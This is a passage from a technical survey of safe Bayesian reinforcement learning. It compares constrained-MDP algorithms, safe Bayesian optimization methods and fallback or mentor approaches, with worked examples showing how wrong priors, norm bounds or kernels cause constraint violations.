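The bridge example involves one decision and one unknown number, but in a larger MDP the risk of an action also depends on what happens several steps later. Mitta and colleagues estimate the probability of entering an unsafe state within m steps by working backwards with the posterior mean transition probabilities. Unsafe states have risk 1. The expected risk of any other state-action pair is the average risk of its possible next states, assuming the agent then takes the actions it believes to be safest.

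This gives the average form of the constraint. To get a posterior probability, they also approximate the variance of the risk, using the variances and covariances of the Dirichlet distributions and how strongly the risk depends on each transition probability. They then apply Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean m and variance V:

P( risk ≤ m + √(V × c / (1 − c)) ) ≥ c

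The agent may take an action if the bound m + √(V × c / (1 − c)) is below a chosen risk limit. The required confidence c starts high and falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so the rule gradually becomes the average form. A second learner picks a permitted action with a high expected reward.

Cantelli's inequality is conservative because it uses only the mean and variance of the distribution, not its shape. On the bridge, it would require b to be at least 52 for 95% confidence, compared with 29 from the exact calculation. In larger problems the guarantee is only approximate, since the mean and variance are approximations. If no action qualifies, the agent takes the one with the lowest expected risk, however high that is.

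Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 400 squares, where the agent had to cross a narrow bridge and slipped in a random direction 4% of the time. The risk limit was 1% over two steps. The table gives averages over ten agents with five possible actions. An episode could also end without a crossing or an accident.

| Pseudo-counts for the intended move and for each other move | Episodes | Successful crossings | Entries into unsafe states |
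|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| 12 and 1 | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
| 96 and 1 | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |

The third prior has the correct mean but led to more accidents than the second. Under the second prior, the agent estimated a 6.25% chance of slipping in any particular wrong direction. The true chance was 1%, so the agent stayed one square farther from danger than it needed to. Under the third prior, the agent went closer because the risk was within its limit. When Mitta and colleagues lowered that limit to 0.33%, the agent with the third prior entered unsafe states only 1.1 times and crossed 421.3 times.

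The uniform prior did badly because it made every action near danger seem to exceed the limit. The agent then chose at random, and if the action turned out well, it kept repeating it and never tried the others. The second prior's advantage also depended on the task. With nine actions, it led to 14.5 accidents, about as many as the accurate prior's 15.4, and only 17.6 crossings.

### Planning for the worst part of the posterior

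Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, build CVaR into the planning itself. They treat two kinds of risk separately. An inner risk measure covers the randomness of the next state when the transition probabilities are known, and an outer one covers the agent's uncertainty about those probabilities. If both are CVaR, the value of a state, counted as a cost to minimise, satisfies

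V(s) = min over a of CVaR_outer[ CVaR_inner( c(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ) ]

For example, suppose a failed bridge crossing has a loss of 1 and the failure rate is known to be 0.03. The outer measure then has no effect, but the inner CVaR at the 5% level is 0.6, because three fifths of the worst 5% of crossings are failures. The CVaR constraint in the first table combines an outer measure with an ordinary average over outcomes.

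In each stage of the algorithm, the agent acts for a while, updates its posterior and draws a number of transition models from it. For every state and action, it calculates the inner risk under each model and uses the outer risk measure to combine the results. It repeats this calculation until the values barely change, then uses the new policy in the next stage, with some random actions to keep exploring. Han and colleagues prove that the error in the values is at most proportional to the outer risk of the distance between the believed and true transition probabilities. The extra caution therefore disappears as the posterior concentrates on the truth.

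Han and colleagues have the agent minimise this risk and set no separate cost threshold. A designer who wanted a constraint would have to apply the same calculation to the cost and reject policies whose result exceeds d. That result would differ from the CVaR of an episode's total expected cost, because the formula reapplies the outer measure at every step.

### Bayesian ambiguity sets

For the fourth form, the designer has to choose the plausible set. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, construct one from the posterior for an agent that learns from logged data and can't experiment. For each state-action pair, the set contains all transition probabilities p close enough to the posterior mean p̄:

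Σ | p(s′) − p̄(s′) | ≤ ψ

The radius ψ is the smallest number for which the true probabilities lie outside the set with posterior probability below δ/(SA). With S states and A actions there are SA such sets, so all of them contain the true probabilities with probability at least 1 − δ. To find ψ, the algorithm draws samples from the posterior, sorts them by distance from the mean and uses the distance at the required quantile.

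The agent then plans as if an opponent chose the worst member of the set at every step:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in the set of { r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) V(s′) }

This gives a policy and a lower bound on its reward. Petrik and Russell don't include a separate cost, but if the same calculation used costs and the opponent maximised them, it would give an upper bound on the policy's cost to compare with d.

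The usual alternative needs no prior and sets ψ to √((2/n) log(SA2^S/δ)), where n is the number of observations of the state-action pair. For a single action with two outcomes, the robot would need 220 crossings without a failure to show with 95% confidence that p is at most 0.1 using the corresponding formula, but only 28 using a uniform prior. The Bayesian set is smaller partly because it uses the exact posterior and partly because it relies on the prior.

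Even the Bayesian set is larger than necessary, because it protects every possible policy at once. Petrik and Russell propose a second method, RSVF, which fits the set to the policy the agent will use. It starts with a small set, finds the best policy for it, and checks whether the set is pessimistic enough for that policy's values. If it isn't, RSVF enlarges the set and repeats the process. The process may never end, in which case the algorithm can fall back on the ordinary Bayesian sets.

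In a test with one transition to five possible states and a 95% confidence target, the lower bound from the ordinary Bayesian sets was never too high. RSVF's bound was too high in about 5% of datasets, which matches the target. In the River Swim problem, none of the robust methods gave too high a bound, so even RSVF was more conservative than necessary.

### Safe PSRL step by step

Robust planning considers many models at once. Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo (2023), in *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation*, keep the simpler approach of posterior sampling, where the agent plans for one model at a time. Their algorithm, Safe PSRL, adds a price on cost and a safety margin. It knows the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1 per step, but not the transition probabilities. In episode k, the agent

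1. draws a model μ_k from the posterior,
2. finds the policy π_k that maximises U(π, μ_k) − (λ_k/η_k) C(π, μ_k),
3. updates the multiplier λ, and
4. follows π_k for H steps and updates the posterior.

The second step is ordinary planning with the reward r − (λ_k/η_k)c, so λ_k/η_k is the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose a failure on the bridge has a cost of 1. The robot switches from the bridge to the road once the penalty exceeds 1 if the sampled failure rate is 0.2, but only once it exceeds 7 if the sampled rate is 0.05.

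The multiplier starts at zero and changes according to

λ_k₊₁ = max{ 0, λ_k + C(π_k, μ_k) − (d − ε_k) }

It rises when the policy's cost in the sampled model exceeds the tightened threshold d − ε_k, and falls when the cost is lower. In the first episode the price is zero, so the agent ignores the constraint altogether. The tightening shrinks over time:

ε_k = 5H^(3/2) √( S²A (log(SAHk) + 1) / (k log(SAHk)) )

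The scale η_k is (d − c₀)H√k, where c₀ is an expected cost below d that the designer knows to be achievable.

The tightening compensates for errors in the sampled models. The total violation over K episodes splits into two sums:

Σ [C(π_k, μ) − d] = Σ [C(π_k, μ) − C(π_k, μ_k)] + Σ [C(π_k, μ_k) − d]

The first sum compares the true and sampled costs of the same policies. Its average grows roughly as √K if the environment comes from the agent's prior, as in the proof of PSRL's regret bound. The update rule keeps the second sum to at most the final multiplier minus the sum of all the ε_k. The multiplier also grows at most as about √K, and Kalagarla and colleagues choose the ε_k so that their sum cancels both the multiplier and the first sum's average.

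Apart from constants and logarithms, the resulting bounds are

Bayesian regret ≤ H^(5/2) S √(AK) / (d − c₀)

total expected violation ≤ K₀(H − d) + H^(3/2) S √(AK₀), with K₀ = 80H³S²A / (d − c₀)²

The bound on violations does not grow with the number of episodes. An earlier algorithm, DOPE, guarantees with high probability that no violations occur, but the designer has to give it a safe policy to start from, while Safe PSRL needs only the number c₀.

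### What Safe PSRL assumes and allows

The guarantee requires that for every model in the support of the prior, some policy has an expected cost of at most c₀. In the bridge example, taking the road is such a policy, whatever the failure rate. But if every action might lead to a costly state, a Dirichlet prior with positive parameters also includes models in which all policies break the constraint. The designer would have to exclude these models from the prior and be right that the true dynamics are not among them.

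The violation bound also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones. With a threshold of 5, one episode with an expected cost of 9 and four episodes with an expected cost of 4 each give a total violation of zero. The bound also averages over environments, so caution in one warehouse can offset accidents in another. This may be acceptable for a budget such as energy use, but it is a weak guarantee if each violation can injure someone.

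The constants are also a problem. For S = 5, A = 2 and H = 10, the expected cost of an episode can't exceed 10, so neither can a meaningful threshold. But ε_k stays above 10 for roughly the first 13,000 episodes. During that time the tightened threshold is negative, so no policy can meet it and the multiplier never falls. With d = 5 and c₀ = 1, K₀ is 250,000 and the first term of the violation bound is 1.25 million, which is the total violation the agent would accumulate by exceeding the threshold by the largest possible amount in each of the first 250,000 episodes.

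Kalagarla and colleagues multiplied the tightening ε_k by 0.05 in their experiment to avoid excessive caution. The agent chose between a fast and a slow wireless service for media streaming, trying to keep a ten-packet buffer from running empty. It could use the fast service at most five times per ten-step episode on average. Without the scaling, ε_k would have exceeded this limit for about 256,000 of the 400,000 episodes. With it, Safe PSRL had much lower regret than DOPE and satisfied the constraint in almost all episodes. A few early policies violated the constraint before the Lagrange multiplier had adjusted.

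In the experiment, the algorithm worked well with less caution than the proof requires, but the task's constraint was easy to meet. It limits only the use of the fast service, so an agent that always picks the slow one meets it whatever the dynamics.

### Other posterior sampling for constrained MDPs

Safe PSRL uses a multiplier because ordinary planning methods can't handle a constraint directly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Posterior Sampling for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2022) compares this approach with linear programming. The linear program finds the fraction of time the agent should spend on each state-action pair, given the cost limit and the sampled transition probabilities. The resulting policy can randomise between actions, which the best policy in a constrained MDP sometimes has to do. Planning with a fixed multiplier gives a deterministic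 policy, so the paper's second algorithm mixes the policies from different episodes. Across three test environments, posterior sampling matched or outperformed algorithms based on optimism.

*Provably Efficient Exploration in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Provodin, Gajane and colleagues, 2023) studies a problem without episodes and drops the requirement that every sampled model have a policy that meets the constraint. If a sampled model has none, the paper's algorithm, PSConRL, takes uniformly random actions until it draws the next model. The paper proves that the sampled models become feasible after about √T steps if the true dynamics allow some policy to stay strictly below the threshold. But random actions are risky in a warehouse with ditches, and the proof excludes traps by assuming that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

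The violation measure adds up only the amounts by which the cost exceeds the threshold, so safe steps can't offset unsafe ones. The stated bound of √T, up to logarithmic factors, can't hold for this measure. Suppose each step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 0.6. The average cost of 0.5 satisfies the constraint, but every step with cost 1 adds 0.4 to the total violation, so the total grows in proportion to T.

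### Enforcing the constraint on every sampled model

A single sample from the posterior may be far too optimistic about the cost. Vignola and colleagues instead draw many models and require the policy to be safe in all of them. Their method, Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning (SBSRL), uses the Gaussian process model for continuous dynamics. It draws M functions f₁, …, f_M from the prior before learning starts. In each episode, it

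1. clips each function so that it stays within all the confidence bands calculated so far,
2. finds the policy with the highest reward under the posterior mean, among those with C(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled function,
3. also requires the policy to visit points where the model is uncertain enough, and
4. runs the policy and updates the Gaussian process.

When no safe policy is informative enough, learning stops, and the agent keeps the safe policy with the highest reward.

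The method doesn't need to know which sample is closest to the truth. If one of them is within ζ of the true dynamics everywhere, its expected cost differs from the true cost by at most

Δ = ζ √D H² c_max / σ_w

where D is the number of state coordinates, H the horizon, c_max the highest cost per step and σ_w the standard deviation of the noise. A policy that satisfies the tightened constraint in all the samples satisfies it in this one, so its true cost is at most d.

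For the safety theorem to hold, the designer must supply a prior mean, a kernel and the same norm bound B used in the confidence bands. At least one policy must also be safe, with some margin, for every function within B√k(z, z) of the prior mean. As in the bridge example, the prior must already imply that the agent's first actions are safe. With enough samples, all the policies SBSRL uses then satisfy the constraint with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

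This guarantee is stronger than Safe PSRL's because it covers each episode separately. It also applies to a fixed environment that needn't have been drawn from the prior, provided the assumptions hold. But it still limits only the expected cost, not the cost of each run.

### How many samples are enough?

At least one sample is close enough to the truth, with probability 1 − δ, if

M ≥ log δ / log( 1 − exp(−D(B²/2 + φ)) )

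The probability that a function drawn from the prior stays within ζ of the prior mean everywhere is exp(−φ), where φ is the small-ball exponent. φ therefore grows as ζ gets smaller. The table uses one state coordinate, δ = 0.01 and φ = 3.

| Norm bound B | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91 |
| 1 | 151 |
| 2 | 682 |
| 3 | about 8,300 |
| 4 | about 275,000 |

A designer who is less sure of the prior mean has to choose a larger B, which requires more computation. Adding state coordinates increases the computation even more, because D multiplies the whole exponent. With four coordinates and B = 2, the formula gives about 2.2 billion samples.

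The required closeness can also be extreme. Suppose the horizon is 100 steps, the highest cost per step is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the initial safe policy has a margin of 1. With one coordinate, ζ must then be below 0.00001, and φ would probably be much larger than 3. A larger ζ would require fewer samples, but the tightening would use up the whole margin.

### Simulation and hardware results

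Vignola and colleagues used only 30 samples in their Gaussian process experiments, fewer than the table requires even for B = 0. The agent had to swing up a pendulum in one simulated task and a pole on a moving cart in the other. The constraints limited the pendulum's speed and the cart's distance from the centre. Over five runs of each task, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode and came close to the best reward. A version that enforced the constraint only on the posterior mean broke it in both tasks.

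The main experiments also used a simpler sampling method than the theorem assumes. They drew a new random prediction at every step, whereas the theorem requires each sample to be one consistent function. In a separate comparison, consistent functions drawn from the prior led to no violations either, but functions redrawn from the posterior each episode caused small violations in the cart task.

For more complex systems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks and required the policy to be safe under each network's predictions. They tested this version on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The networks first learned from 25,000 transitions recorded under a safe but slower policy, and the car then continued learning for 75 episodes. In three repetitions, it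 improved on the initial policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. A version that used the networks' average prediction had higher costs during training.

In five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a four-legged robot, the neural version also stayed within the limit in every episode. These results suggest that disagreement between a few models can be a useful warning, but the safety theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Five networks trained on the same data could all make the same mistake, and the policy would then look safe in all of them.

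## How does a wrong prior lead to broken constraints?

Suppose the robot may cross the bridge as long as its posterior mean for the failure rate is at most 0.1. Its designer believes that such bridges almost never fail and gives it a Beta(1, 99) prior, but the true failure rate is 0.3. After n crossings with f failures, the posterior mean is (1 + f)/(100 + n), so the robot keeps crossing as long as

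f ≤ 9 + 0.1n

The bridge fails on about 30% of crossings, so the robot stops after about 45 crossings and 13 or 14 failures. A bridge at the permitted limit would have failed only four or five times in that many crossings.

The number of failures depends more on the prior than on the bridge. If the bridge failed every time, the robot would still fail 11 times before it stopped. If the bridge's failure rate were 0.15, the robot would typically cross on all 100 trips and fail about 15 times. A Beta(10, 990) prior has the same mean as Beta(1, 99) but ten times the pseudo-counts. Under that prior, the robot would cross the original bridge on all 100 trips and fail about 30 times.

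A stricter rule helps, but it relies on the same prior. Suppose the robot may cross only while it is at least 95% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1. The prior makes it 99.997% sure at the start, so it doesn't stop until about its seventh failure, after some 23 crossings.

Monitoring the reward would not reveal the violations either. A bridge with a failure rate of 0.3 earns an average of 0.7 per trip and the road earns 0.6, so the robot earns about 4.5 more by breaking the rule 45 times than it would by taking the road.

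A robot with a Beta(1, 1) prior makes the opposite error. It never crosses, even if the true failure rate is 0.05, so it loses reward but breaks no rule. Experience corrects excess optimism more easily than excess pessimism, but excess optimism is worse for safety because the robot discovers its error through the failures that the rule should have prevented.

### Harm that later learning cannot undo

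In the Beta(1, 99) example, the expected number of failures exceeds the limit by 0.2 per crossing, or 9 in total. If the robot then takes the road for the rest of 10,000 trips, the average excess is 0.0009 per trip. Regret bounds rely on this kind of averaging, since an early loss matters less the longer the agent acts well.

The averaging makes sense only if staff can repair the bridge and the robot after each failure. If a failure destroys the robot or kills someone, the first failure matters most. It happens on about the third crossing on average, when the robot's estimate of the failure rate is still only about 0.02.

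In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most algorithms with regret guarantees assume that all mistakes are recoverable and essentially try every possible behaviour. They study a problem in which each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these payoffs.

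Suppose the probability of a catastrophe on trip t is 0.1/√t. The agent's chance of avoiding a catastrophe on every trip is 15% over the first 100 trips and about two in a billion over 10,000. Yet by the usual standard the agent is learning well, because the average probability per trip falls from about 1.9% over the first 100 trips to 0.2% over 10,000.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) therefore requires the total regret, not just the average, to approach zero as the time horizon grows. The total cannot fall from one step to the next, but an agent with a longer horizon can keep it lower by being more careful from the start. For example, if the agent keeps its total risk of catastrophe at 1/√T over T trips, that risk is 10% for 100 trips and 1% for 10,000.

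### From believed risk to true risk

An agent with a wrong prior also misjudges how likely it is to break a constraint. For example, the warehouse cart gives a weight of 0.9 to a dry ramp when half of all ramps are oily. Taking the ramp breaks the cost constraint only if the ramp is oily, so the cart puts the probability of a violation at 10% when it is actually 50%.

The change-of-measure argument for regret also applies to probabilities. If no MDP is more than C times as probable under the true distribution as under the agent's prior, a violation probability of 1% under the prior can be as high as C% under the true distribution. In the cart example, C is 5 and the true probability reaches this limit. A designer who wants a true probability below 1% and suspects that C could be 20 has to require a probability below 0.05% under the prior. As with regret, there is no such limit if the prior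 rules out the true dynamics.

The total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0.4 for the cart, also limits the risk, because the true probability of a violation is at most the believed probability plus this distance. Unlike the corresponding penalty for regret, this added term does not grow with the number of decisions, even for the probability of any violation during the whole learning period. It can still matter a great deal when the target is small, since a distance of 0.01 can raise a risk of 1% to 2%.

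The change-of-measure argument fails if safe episodes can offset unsafe ones, as they can in the guarantee for Safe PSRL. With a cost threshold of 0.25, the expected cost of taking a ramp is 0.15 below the threshold if the ramp is dry and 0.45 above it if the ramp is oily. Expected cost minus the threshold averages −0.09 under the cart's prior and +0.15 under the true distribution. Five times −0.09 is −0.45, which is not an upper bound on 0.15. The argument works only for a quantity that is never negative. If only the amounts above the threshold are counted, the average is 0.045 under the prior, and five times this is 0.225, which equals the average under the true distribution.

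### Norm bounds that are too small or too large

The most detailed tests of wrong priors and safety come from safe Bayesian optimization, a simpler problem without state transitions. An algorithm looks for the input with the highest value of an unknown function, such as the controller setting with the best performance. It may try only inputs whose value is above a safety threshold, and it starts with at least one input known to be safe. The SafeOpt algorithm tries an input only if the confidence band of its Gaussian process implies that the input is safe. The width of this band depends on the norm bound B.

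*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions with a norm of 10. Each function's safety threshold was slightly below the function's average value, so a substantial share of inputs was unsafe. SafeOpt ran 10,000 times on each function, with up to 20 tries per run and a permitted failure probability of 1%. Final performance measures the value of the best input found, on a scale from 0% at the safety threshold to 100% at the function's maximum.

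| Width of the confidence band | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed factor of 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| From B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| From B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| From B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |

With B = 2.5, the average violation rate is below the permitted 1%, but the rate for the worst function was 13 times that limit. The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function, so a designer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that it still held and miss the environments in which a wrong prior is dangerous.

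Choosing a very large bound is a poor solution because the algorithm often fails to start. Even with the correct bound, it failed to start in almost a third of runs, because the band has to cover every function with a norm of up to 10. With twice that bound, it failed to start in over two thirds.

Smaller demonstrations show the same pattern. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs when the bound on the function's norm was 1 but the true norm was 5, while a bound of 25 kept it from finding the best input in the available time. SafeOpt also often broke constraints in simulated control tasks when the bound was small, for example by crashing a lunar lander. In *PACSBO*, a bound of 0.4 for a function with a norm of 2 led to unsafe trials.

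### Wrong kernels

The kernel is also part of the prior, and a wrong kernel can lead to broken constraints even when the norm bound is correct. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* gave SafeOpt a kernel whose length scale, the distance over which values stay similar, was four times too long. The algorithm then extrapolated too far from the data and broke the constraint. The size of the effect is unclear, because the paper gives a violation rate of 12.57% over all runs but only 9.43% for the worst function, and an average cannot exceed the worst case. A length scale five times too short hurt the algorithm's performance. The wrong type of kernel with the correct length scale made little difference to performance.

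Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) tested a similar error in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. They used a single constraint function with a norm of 1.69 and a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. The values at two points three units apart have a correlation of about 0.004 under the true kernel but 0.54 under the wrong one, so a safe result at one point makes the other look much safer than it should.

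SafeOpt had no violations with the correct kernel and a large enough norm bound. With the wrong kernel, more than 10% of its tries were unsafe, although it is designed to avoid all unsafe tries. In another test, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the safety measurements and set the norm bound to ten times the true norm. With the wrong kernel, SafeOpt still broke the constraint too often unless the noise was large. More noise helped because it widened the confidence band.

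Every trial in these tests starts afresh, so a bad prediction spoils only that trial. In an MDP, prediction errors can add up over many steps, and an unsafe state can persist. The tests may therefore understate the harm that a wrong prior over transition dynamics can cause.

### What the protections need instead

Several methods try to keep an agent safe without relying completely on the prior. Some give a safety guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior, while others still depend on the designer's guess, but in a different part of the method.

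| Protection | Does safety still depend on the prior? | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the slope | No | Correct limits on the slope and the noise |
| Norm estimated from data | Yes, through the random functions behind the estimate | A true function that resembles those random functions |
| Online conformal prediction | No | Feedback on every try, a known safe option and tolerance for some violations |
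| Fallback to a safe policy | Yes, through the predicted cost of falling back | A policy that is safe under every plausible model |
| Asking a mentor | No, if the agent can learn the mentor's policy | A competent mentor whose type of policy is learnable |
| Pessimism with a mentor | Yes, through the prior weight of the true model | A competent mentor and a list of models that includes the true one |

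### A limit on the slope

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes LoSBO, which separates safety from the choice of what to try. It assumes that the function never changes by more than L per unit of distance (a Lipschitz bound) and that measurement noise never exceeds E. If a try at x gives the measurement y, another input x′ is certainly safe if

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ threshold

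Suppose the safety threshold is 0, the measurement is 3, the noise is at most E = 0.5 and the function changes by at most L = 2 per unit. All inputs within 1.25 units of the measured input are safe. LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to choose among the safe inputs, but a wrong kernel or norm bound can only make the search less efficient. If L and E are correct, safety is certain and not just probable.

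In the experiment with 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations. It failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm bound. It could use a narrow confidence band to choose what to try because its safety did not depend on the band. However, there is no proof that LoSBO always explores enough, and it may get stuck on some unusual functions.

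The experiment did not test a wrong L, because L came from the true function, with 10% added. In the example above, if the function can really change by 4 per unit, an input 1.25 units away could have a value as low as −2.5. Fiedler and colleagues suggest that engineers can obtain L, unlike a norm bound, from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as a norm.

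A slope can also be very steep where a system becomes unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a constant *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999, a distance of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps, and with *a* = 1.0001 it grows to about 22,000. A single limit on the slope that covers this jump would be so large that the algorithm could hardly explore anywhere.

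### Estimating the norm from data

PACSBO and its 2025 successor, presented in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, keep SafeOpt's confidence band but estimate B, the bound on the unknown function's norm, during the search. Both generate many random functions that fit the observations and calculate their norms. PACSBO requires B to be at least the average of these norms plus a margin for sampling error. In an example with a true norm of 1, this minimum fell from 5.71 with five observations to 2.96 with 20 and 1.71 with 50.

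The random functions act as a new prior. PACSBO assumes that their average norm is at least the true norm, but this is false for some functions. The risk of this is greatest when the true norm is large, there are few observations, and the designer has set a low limit on how much the random functions can vary.

The successor instead assumes that the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution, and uses a value near the top of the random norms as its estimate. The estimate was too low for 2 of 200 test functions, well below the permitted error rate of 10%. But the test was favourable because its functions came from a random procedure much like the one behind the estimate.

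*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* acknowledges that its method imposes a prior on the function. The method improves on a fixed guess by using an estimate that responds to data, but its safety guarantee still depends on the prior. The safety theorem also permits a fairly high risk. With the settings in the experiments, the probability of staying safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this bound holds with 99% confidence. In practice, the method stayed safe in six simulated control tasks and on a real pendulum.

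### Adjusting caution after each violation

Online conformal prediction uses feedback on past errors to adjust how wide a model's uncertainty intervals should be. Zhang and colleagues combine it with SafeOpt in an algorithm called SAFE-BOCP, which keeps the share of unsafe tries below a chosen rate α whatever the constraint function looks like. After each try, it updates a score:

Δ_t₊₁ = Δ_t + η(error − α′)

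The error is 1 if the input tried was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the speed of adjustment, and α′ is slightly below α. A higher score widens the confidence band. Once the score reaches 1, the band becomes infinitely wide, so the algorithm may only try inputs known to be safe at the start. These cause no errors, so the score falls again. This limits the score and therefore the number of errors.

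Suppose the algorithm has 50 tries, α = 0.1 and η = 2, and the score starts at 0. Then α′ is about 0.071. If the first try is unsafe, the score rises to 1.86 and the algorithm has to use known safe inputs for the next seven tries. It can make at most five unsafe tries in total, even if the kernel is completely wrong.

In the experiments, SAFE-BOCP stayed within its target violation rate with both the correct and the wrong kernel. With the correct kernel and a valid norm bound, it reached 84.5% of the best possible value, compared with about 83% for SafeOpt. When safety measurements are noisy, the algorithm adds a margin before it counts a try as safe. The guarantee then holds with a chosen probability and requires a limit on how likely large noise values are.

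This method's guarantee does not depend on the prior, but only because it permits a certain number of violations. The target rate cannot be zero, and the rule does not limit how serious each violation is. That may be acceptable for film recommendations, one of the applications Zhang and colleagues tested, where a violation is a film the user rates below 4 out of 5. The method does not help if the first failure is irreversible, because the algorithm becomes more cautious only after an error. It also needs a safe option at every try, which a cart in a ditch may not have.

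### Falling back on a safe policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, deal with unknown transition dynamics directly. The designer supplies a cautious policy, for example from a simulator or recorded data, and their algorithm, SOOPER, explores only while it can still fall back on this policy. Before each action, it adds

- the cost so far in the episode, and
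- a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy.

If the cost so far plus the action's estimated further cost is below the cost limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it switches to the cautious policy. For example, with a limit of 5 and a cost so far of 2, the agent may take an action with an estimated further cost of 2.5 but not 3.5 (ignoring discounting).

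SOOPER plans in a learned model where an episode ends as soon as the agent would have to fall back on the cautious policy. The agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that policy would still earn, so it learns to avoid the fallback when it can safely do better. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER's average regret falls to zero under their assumptions.

The cautious policy must meet the constraint under every model that is plausible at the start. Its true expected cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. A policy can be safe from the usual starting point and still fail this second condition. For example, a robot that always takes the road is safe at the start of a trip, but this policy doesn't help if the robot is already halfway across a failing bridge.

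The theorem also assumes a known norm bound B, known Lipschitz constants and a set of plausible models that contains the true dynamics. If B is too small, the agent may underestimate the cost of falling back and switch too late. To prevent this, the theorem adds a very large penalty for model uncertainty to the estimated cost. Suppose costs are at most 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, there are four state coordinates, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the confidence band extends three standard deviations on each side. The penalty is then 8,910 per unit of model uncertainty at each step. The estimate falls below the highest possible cost only if the model's standard deviation is below about 0.0001.

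In practice, Wendl and colleagues used a group of neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. SOOPER met the constraints throughout learning in five simulated tasks where the true dynamics differed from those used to train the cautious policy. On a real race car that had to avoid three tyres, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the cost limit in all five repetitions.

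SOOPER starts a new episode after each attempt, which is not always possible outside a laboratory. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies an agent that learns in a single continuous run. The agent's plan must satisfy the constraints and end in a known safe region under every plausible model. Under at least one of these models, the plan must also visit a state that would provide new information. If the agent ends up somewhere else, the difference between the predicted and actual result is also informative.

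Prajapat and colleagues prove that such an agent learns the dynamics accurately enough in finite time and stays safe with high probability. But it cannot discover safe behavior that it could reach only through unsafe behavior. The guarantee also requires a correct norm bound, so it can fail because of the same error that caused constraint violations in the SafeOpt experiments.

### Asking a mentor

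An agent can also ask for help from a mentor who already knows how to act safely. Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an algorithm either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary problem, where no mistake is catastrophic, their algorithm's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help both approach zero as the time horizon grows.

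This guarantee doesn't require a prior over the dynamics, because it compares the agent with the mentor. Instead, the designer has to be right about the class of policies. The agent is also only about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, an agent that imitates the mentor for 100 rounds has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) pairs a Bayesian agent with a mentor. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across its most probable models. It sometimes lets the mentor act, and it learns from the results. If the true environment is among its models and the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it does not cause kinds of events that have never happened before. It eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability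 that it asks for help goes to zero.

The agent has to be more pessimistic when the true model has a lower prior weight. When an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the probability that the true model's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight always stays at or above 0.0005. If it does, any set of models that contains more than 99.95% of the total weight will include the true model.

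Suppose the robot gives a weight of 0.99 to a failure rate of 0.01 and 0.01 to a failure rate of 0.8. Its average estimate of the failure rate is about 0.02, so the posterior-mean rule would let it cross. The pessimistic robot has to include the rate of 0.8, under which a crossing earns only 0.2 on average, so it does not cross on its own. After the mentor crosses successfully twice, the weight on 0.8 falls to about 0.0004 and the robot can ignore it. If the true rate is 0.8, there is only a 4% chance that the mentor's first two crossings both succeed and mislead the robot.

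With a prior weight of 0.0001 on the true model, the set would need more than 99.9995% of the total weight to give the same protection. If the prior gives the true model no weight, no amount of pessimism guarantees that the set will include it.

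## How can a prior be chosen?

A designer can use a general-purpose prior, which requires no knowledge of the environment, or base the prior on expert knowledge, simulators, earlier data or related tasks. A designer who trusts none of these priors can plan for the worst possible prior or work with a set of priors at once.

### Uniform, Jeffreys and sparse priors
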